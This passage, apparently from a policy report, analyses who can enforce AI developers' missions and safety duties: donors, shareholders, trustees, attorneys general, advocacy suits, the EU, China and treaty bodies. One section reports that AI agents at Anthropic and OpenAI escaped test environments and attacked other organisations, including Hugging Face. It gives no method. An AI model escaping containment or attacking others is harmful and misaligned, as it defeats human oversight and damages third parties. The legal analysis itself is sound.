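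In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would instead review Judge Gonzalez Rogers's decision. If Musk won the appeal, they would probably rule only that he had sued in time, and another trial would have to settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

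Time limits on lawsuits create a problem for a donor who thinks a charity is gradually abandoning its mission. OpenAI moved away from its original structure over many years, through a for-profit arm, several rounds of investment and the removal of the profit caps. A donor who sues at the first step may struggle to show much harm, but waiting until the last step may mean missing the deadline. The limits also protect a charity's managers, who would struggle to raise money if any early donor could challenge a decision ten years later.

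Musk's motives were mixed at best. He runs a competitor, and undoing OpenAI's structure would have damaged OpenAI, which called the suit attempted sabotage. His motives affect how far the public can rely on donors like him to enforce a mission, though not whether OpenAI broke its promises. A donor may both sue and settle for private reasons, whereas the attorneys general cannot drop their objections in exchange for a commercial agreement.

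### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Shareholders can sue the directors of OpenAI's company or Anthropic over how they balance profit and the public benefit, normally in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade publicly, at least $2 million worth.

A public listing therefore matters for enforcement because it lets smaller investors qualify. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly, and 2% of the company is worth roughly $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft can meet that threshold, but few others could. If OpenAI listed its shares, a campaign group with $2 million to invest could qualify, as has been possible at Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November.

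Hardly any shareholders have used this right. In May 2025, more than a decade after Delaware created public benefit corporations, Not For Private Gain said there was no known reported case of shareholders enforcing the public benefit. Law professor Michael Dorff, who signed the letter, has written a book on these corporations.

There are few cases because shareholders have little reason to sue a company for putting profit first. They would be asking it to earn less, any damages would go to the company rather than to the shareholder who paid the lawyers, and the court would apply a lenient test to the directors' decision. A shareholder is much more likely to sue a board for being too generous to the public. The same test would protect the board in that case, which helps directors who want to be cautious.

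The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it is a large shareholder with a legal duty to the mission. It could sue the company's directors, but it probably never will, because it can replace them and nine of its own directors also sit on the company's board.

### Who can sue Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot easily bring such a suit because its single share is far below either threshold. The trustees would instead have to enforce the mission by replacing directors, so the public depends on them to use that power.

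If the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) do not enforce the company's mission, someone would have to take them to court. Under the trust agreement, only Anthropic and groups of its long-standing shareholders are known to have that right. How large a stake those shareholders need, and how long they must have held it, is not public. Delaware's attorney general supervises charitable trusts, but the LTBT probably isn't one, because its purpose includes investors' returns.

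Most of those with the right to sue are therefore the people the trust exists to restrain. Suppose the trustees fill the board seats they control with friends of the chief executive, and these directors ignore warnings about a new model. Anthropic could sue the directors, but they would have to approve the lawsuit themselves. Shareholders could also sue, but they would have little reason to while the share price was rising.

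Suppose the trustees choose directors who take Anthropic's most profitable model off the market for a year. Shareholders would have the right to sue and a strong motive to do so. They could argue that the trustees had neglected the part of their purpose that concerns investors. The trustees might win, but they would know that choosing cautious directors could lead to a lawsuit and that doing nothing almost certainly would not.

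Some protection for investors is reasonable, since the trustees have great power over other people's money. Anthropic could correct the imbalance by adding an enforcer with no financial interest, such as a retired judge or a university, who would have access to the trustees' records. The founders could also use the company's right to sue if they thought the trustees were neglecting safety, but they can currently influence the board more directly.

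### Lawsuits on the public's behalf

Members of the public cannot enforce the mission of OpenAI or Anthropic, so campaigners have turned to laws that apply to every business. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide.

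The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair-competition law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that building models nobody can control violates the state's policies on safe AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Existing products could stay on sale.

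This approach can also be used against Google and Meta, where no charity or trust has a mission to enforce. The plaintiffs don't have to prove what a company promised, only that its conduct is unfair or unlawful. But winning would not strengthen any obligation OpenAI and Anthropic have to benefit humanity.

To sue under this California law, private plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm that the companies' models could cause, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

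A judge might also think that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry. California's legislators considered the dangers of frontier models when they passed SB 53, and chose to require safety plans and incident reports. The plaintiffs' best evidence is what the companies have published. In a filing on 10 November, for example, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Such warnings show how bad the harm could be, but the plaintiffs may also need to show how likely the next model is to cause it.

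State governments are making similar requests. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the court to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October. They want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has far fewer OpenAI jobs to lose than California, so its attorney general is freer to ask for drastic measures, though he has just as much interest in winning votes.

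California's own suit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on much the same laws as the nonprofits' case, and the state does not have to prove that it lost money. If a court restricts a developer's models in the next few years, it will probably do so under laws like these, because the plaintiffs do not need to prove what a mission means.

| Enforcer | What they can demand | Likely motive | Use so far |
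| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | That OpenAI's charity follow its mission and the 2025 terms | Public duty, votes and local jobs | Helped keep the charity in control in 2025; no known lawsuit over the terms |
| Any state's attorney general | Penalties and limits on models, under general state law | Public duty and votes | Suits against OpenAI by California, Florida and eight other states |
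| Donors | That a charity respect the conditions of their gifts | Belief in the cause, or rivalry | Musk lost because he sued too late |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | That directors balance profit with the public benefit | Mostly profit | No reported case as of May 2025 |
| Anthropic and groups of its long-standing shareholders | That the LTBT's trustees follow the trust's purpose | Profit and control of the company | None known |
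| Advocacy groups | An end to unfair or unlawful business practices | Their own causes | Suit against five developers in November 2026; no ruling yet |

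## Which country's law reaches a developer

Enforcing a mission or a safety law requires a court or regulator with power over the developer. A developer can incorporate in Delaware, do research in London, run its models in Abu Dhabi and sell them in a hundred countries, and each of those places has some authority over what happens there. But only the law of the state of incorporation sets the directors' duties and how shareholders can remove them.

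This rule suits supporters of founder control, because a founder with enough votes can choose the state. Supporters of a shared board object that it gives nearly everyone in the world no say over directors whose decisions affect them. People who want governments to set the rules have less reason to object, since a government can ban a product without changing the board.

### Directors' duties and the state of incorporation

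Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts settle disputes among a company's directors, managers and shareholders by the law of the state where it incorporated. Without this doctrine, a company with shareholders in all fifty states might face fifty sets of rules for electing its board. OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs how their directors weigh profit against the mission. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California law governs their offices, employment contracts and the safety plans they must publish.

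California has tried, by statute, to extend its company law to some private companies that incorporate elsewhere but do most of their business in the state. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on that statute to demand a separate vote on a merger, which would have let it block the deal. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected the demand because Examen was a Delaware company and Delaware law gave the investor no such vote. California does, however, supervise out-of-state charities that operate there.

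### What SpaceX gained by leaving Delaware

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two years earlier. Sen, Kerber and McGee report for Reuters that Elon Musk abandoned Delaware after a judge there struck down a Tesla pay package worth $56 billion. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, after SpaceX had left. Once its board and shareholders approve, a company can change its state of incorporation by filing papers, without moving any staff.

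Texas made the move more valuable in 2025 by passing Senate Bill 29. According to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), the law creates presumptions in favour of directors, narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records and lets a company require shareholders to hold a stake of up to 3% before they can sue on its behalf.

| | Ordinary Delaware company | SpaceX |
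| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake needed to sue directors on the company's behalf | One share, if the holder owned it at the time of the alleged wrong | 3% of the company |
| When directors may have to pay damages | Disloyalty, bad faith and, unless the charter excuses it, gross negligence | Fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's powers, or knowingly breaking the law |
| Where shareholders sue | Usually Delaware's Court of Chancery or a federal court | The Texas Business Court, or private arbitration |
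| Can shareholders sue as a group? | Yes | Not under its bylaws |

Three per cent of SpaceX was worth about $37 billion at its valuation before the listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). One shareholder brought the Delaware case over contaminated ice cream, which confirmed that directors must try to monitor their company's main risks. If xAI's managers ignored repeated warnings about a dangerous model and SpaceX's directors never asked about them, only Musk and a few very large investors would own enough shares to bring a similar case. Texas judges would not have to follow the Delaware precedent either.

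The route to arbitration is indirect. Mohsen Manesh, the law professor who wrote the Bloomberg Government article, explains how it works:

1. The bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024.
2. Under federal law, only federal courts can hear claims of fraud under the Securities Exchange Act, so the Texas court has to turn those claims away.
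3. The bylaws send any claim that the court cannot take to private arbitrators.

Manesh thinks shareholders mainly lose the right to bring a class action, in which thousands of people with small losses sue together. The arbitrators must otherwise follow rules much like a court's and give reasons for their decisions. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that these terms may discourage lawsuits against the company and its directors, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Courts have not yet decided whether all of these terms are valid.

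Defenders of Texas law prefer its written rules to Delaware's broad standards of fairness, which judges apply case by case, so a ruling can surprise a board years later. But competition between states tends to favour whoever decides where to incorporate, and at SpaceX that is Musk. Delaware responded to the departures in 2025 by making it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals with a company from lawsuits.

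### How xAI dropped its public mission

xAI chose Nevada when Musk founded it in 2023, and it began as a public benefit corporation. It gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* says the change came to light the following year, when CNBC reported on records at Nevada's secretary of state. No attorney general had grounds to defend the mission, because xAI was a business and not a charity.

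Two Nevada companies were also formed in January 2026 to help carry out the merger with SpaceX, according to The D&O Diary (2026), which describes Nevada law as comparatively friendly to management. Directors of Nevada companies generally pay damages only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. xAI's Texas parent can choose xAI's directors regardless of where xAI is now incorporated.

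Anthropic's founders would find it harder to move their company. Their 50.1% would help them greatly in the shareholders' vote, but the board would have to approve the move first, and the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could oppose it. If the company moved to Texas or Nevada, the trust would remain a Delaware trust, but the new state's law would determine what the trust's special share could do. The trustees therefore have reason to treat a proposal to reincorporate as a proposal to change their own powers.

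### How EU law follows a model

A developer's duties under the EU's AI Act stay the same if it moves from one American state to another. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. Before offering a model there, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers officials' questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell officials why. Developers of free, open models do not need a representative unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

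Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Its officials can demand technical records, examine how a model works, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). They can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

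The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or about $2 billion at the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than the fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, 55 days without European sales would cost as much as the largest possible fine. The Commission can therefore put much more pressure on a company with many European customers than on one that sells mainly elsewhere.

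Other European laws apply to other parts of the business. ChatGPT has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the level at which the Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on an online service. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

SpaceX came under European law as a seller of shares. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) needed approval from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, before the company could offer up to 55.6 million shares, worth $9 billion at the maximum price, to small investors in seven European countries. BaFin checked that the document was complete, comprehensible and consistent, but did not have to decide whether Texas law treats shareholders fairly.

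### The planned investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission may soon test how far the AI Act reaches. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or possibly January. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

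The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to the models involved. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not cover testing, but argues that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face.

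That argument fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. An escaped model can harm a European company as much as one on sale, but nobody has offered it to customers. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Both companies signed the EU's code of practice, which asks developers to manage the risks of their most capable models throughout development and after release. They are already subject to the Act because they sell other models in Europe, so the Commission only has to show that their duties extend to models still in testing.

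If the companies won, the EU could not use the Act against a developer whose unreleased models caused harm in Europe until those models were on sale. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that waiting could be dangerous. If the Commission won, a developer might have to answer to the EU for research done entirely in California. President Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, would probably object.

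### Can the EU reach the parent's board?

The AI Act does not let the Commission appoint, dismiss or disqualify the directors of an American company. Officials can order OpenAI to withdraw a model from Europe, but not to replace Sam Altman or add a safety researcher to the board. They can fine the parent company if it provides the model. The code of practice covers risk oversight, but signing it is voluntary.

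European law can still affect directors indirectly. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly let their company break the law breach their duty of loyalty, so an EU fine could lead to a shareholder lawsuit in Delaware. But a shareholder who wanted to sue SpaceX's directors over a similar fine on xAI would first need to own 3% of SpaceX.

The EU has more direct power when control of a company changes hands. In 2001 it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US Justice Department had been willing to allow the deal with limited conditions. The EU could review the merger because of the companies' sales. According to an analysis on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the threshold was a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with each company selling more than €250 million in Europe. The EU could stop a particular buyer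 from taking over Honeywell, but it could not choose who ran the company. A company that tried to buy a frontier developer with large European sales might face the same obstacle.

### Companies founded in China and registered abroad

Many Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. The parent can sell shares to foreign investors while its subsidiaries do the work in China. Cayman law governs the duties of the parent's directors, but the Chinese government has power over the subsidiaries' staff, offices and computers. The government's review of Meta's purchase of Manus shows how much that power can matter.

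Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. A Beijing company called Butterfly Effect developed an early version. A Singapore company with the same name then took over the product, and in mid-2025 the headquarters and core staff moved to Singapore. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), the original Chinese company was dissolved and the Singapore company had a Cayman parent, though Chambers could not confirm the Cayman parent. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

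Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, which was on paper a Singaporean company. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to cancel the deal (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)). It was the first time China had used its foreign investment security rules to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, and Chinese law does not allow an appeal.

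Whether the rules covered the deal is debatable. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that they apply to transactions inside China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Chambers offers a plausible argument that they did. Chinese law also covers "indirect" foreign investment, and the agency's order referred to a project, not a particular company. The agency may have regarded Manus as one continuous project that began in China, regardless of where its owners later registered it. That reasoning is broad, and it leaves founders unsure how many ties they must cut before they can sell.

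China could also put pressure on individuals. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave the country, although the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of this. Registering in Singapore gives a company little protection if its founders are in Beijing. Meta had its own reason to comply, since it earns billions of dollars a year from advertisers in China.

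The deal was undone over the following months. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September 2026 with its founders still in charge, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*. In October its parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that included the Chinese technology company Tencent (Reuters' *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*). Earlier press reports valued the parent at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had offered. The two founders who had reportedly been unable to leave China appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, and Manus is now also building products for the Chinese market, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

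Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer. But the case has affected companies that do train their own:

- StepFun, a Shanghai developer with state investors, is giving up its Cayman structure before a planned listing in Hong Kong, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was considering the same step, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.
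- Officials have reportedly told both companies and ByteDance to refuse American money unless the government approves it (The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*).
- Since 16 October 2026, a company must register with the government before control of certain Chinese technologies, including some in AI, passes to a foreigner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this requirement took effect at once, while the government was still taking comments on the wider export rules.

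Chinese founders who want foreign investors or a foreign buyer therefore need Beijing's consent in practice, even if their company's documents never mention it. The United States similarly forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business. ByteDance could read the government's reasons and challenge them up to the Supreme Court, though it lost. Manus had no such opportunity after the order, although Chinese rules allow companies to negotiate with officials before an order is issued.

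### Treaty organisations and national courts

An international body might be harder for any one government to control, because a treaty can protect an organisation, such as the physics laboratory CERN, from lawsuits and searches in its member countries. Without that protection, the country that hosts the headquarters could use its courts to control the shared project.

Immunity can also leave victims without a remedy. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and about 10,000 people died in the epidemic that followed. Victims sued in New York, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the UN was immune. The treaty that grants this immunity also requires the UN to provide some way to settle such claims. The UN had never given the victims a hearing, but the court decided that the UN's immunity did not depend on meeting that requirement.

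Some international organisations have less protection from lawsuits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), villagers from western India sued a branch of the World Bank over pollution from a power plant it had helped to finance. The US Supreme Court held that the lender had only the immunity of a foreign government, which people can sometimes sue over commercial activities. The villagers still lost, because lower courts then found that the case mainly concerned conduct in India.

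A joint government project to build AI, such as the proposed "Intelsat for AGI", would raise the same problem on a larger scale. If one of its models helped criminals shut down hospitals, patients might have nobody to sue. The member governments could prevent this by writing a claims tribunal and a compensation fund into the treaty and making the project's immunity depend on both. They would have to do this at the start, because a project that already had full immunity would have little reason to accept a tribunal later.

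### ICANN and the sale of .org

ICANN has directors from every region of the world, but no treaty created it. It is a California charity, so the state's attorney general supervises it like any other.

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org addresses to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. About ten million websites and other services, many of them belonging to charities, used .org addresses, and their owners feared higher prices and weaker protection for free speech. The sale needed ICANN's consent. On 15 April 2020 Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse and saying his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and nonprofits. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April.

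The letter may not have decided the matter, because the board also objected to the $360 million of debt the registry would take on and to replacing a nonprofit owner with one that had to satisfy investors. But the directors knew that Becerra could take ICANN to court if it consented.

Charities in Kenya and India benefited from the decision but had no vote in California. They might have fared worse if the state's interests had differed from theirs. Similarly, if a developer shared its board among regions but remained a Delaware company, American officials could still sue it or restrict its exports. But California law also allowed someone to hold ICANN to its stated purpose, a recourse that people harmed by a treaty body with legal immunity often lack.

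### One developer, five places

Rowan is an invented developer. Its parent is a Delaware company, and a California charity owns all its shares. A London subsidiary does much of the research. Customers across the EU buy the models through a representative in Dublin, and many of the models run in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Rowan releases a model that criminals use to shut down hospital computers in Germany and Kenya. Engineers in London had noticed the danger two months earlier.

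| Who can act | Demand documents | Fine the company | Halt sales | Remove the parent's directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | In the EU | No |
| US Commerce Department | Yes, to enforce export controls | Yes, for breaking export controls | To foreigners | No |
| California attorney general | Yes, above all from the charity | Through a court, up to $1 million per violation of the state's AI safety law | By asking a court | Indirectly, by asking a court to remove the charity's directors |
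| The charity | Yes, as shareholder | No | Indirectly, through the directors it chooses | Yes |
| Delaware's Court of Chancery | For a shareholder with a proper purpose | No, but it can award damages | Rarely | In narrow cases, such as a director's felony conviction |
| British authorities | Mainly from the London subsidiary | Yes, for example under data protection law | In limited cases | No, though a court can ban people from running British companies |
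| Abu Dhabi's government | From the data centre | Under local law | By closing the data centre | No |

The Commerce Department could probably act fastest, since its June 2026 letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Commerce also controls exports of the advanced American chips in the data centre, so it has a second way to pressure Rowan. Abu Dhabi could cut the power within hours, but Rowan might be able to run the same model elsewhere the next day. The Commission could order a withdrawal from the EU after questioning the company, and Rowan would then have to decide whether to keep selling in the rest of the world.

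Changing the people in charge would take much longer, possibly months or years. If the charity's directors refused to dismiss the company's board, California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the directors had seriously breached their duty. The judge could remove them, and their successors could then elect a new company board. No foreign government could start this process, and a bad decision about one model might not be enough to justify it.

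The German hospitals would have the Commission's support, but the Kenyan ones would have much less help. Kenya could ban the model, but that would have little effect on Rowan if it had few customers there. Kenyan patients might sue in an American court, but they would have to prove that Rowan was responsible for what the criminals did. A country's influence over a developer depends largely on how much business it can take away, so the countries that would struggle most to repair the damage may also have the least power to prevent it.

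The engineers' warning might also have failed to reach anyone with the power to act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with developers, and appears to have no power to order them to hold a model back. The European Commission accepts that its rules do not normally apply during testing. The London subsidiary's directors might have had the evidence but no authority over the release. That authority lay with the parent's directors, who might never have seen the evidence. During those two months, Rowan's own rules on reporting danger to its board might have mattered more than the law of any country outside the United States.

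Two governments could also give Rowan contradictory orders. If Commerce barred foreigners from using the model without a licence, as it did with Anthropic's in June, the ban would presumably cover the Commission's inspectors. Rowan could ask Commerce for a licence, but if Commerce refused, it would have to either keep the inspectors out and risk a European fine or let them in and risk an American penalty.
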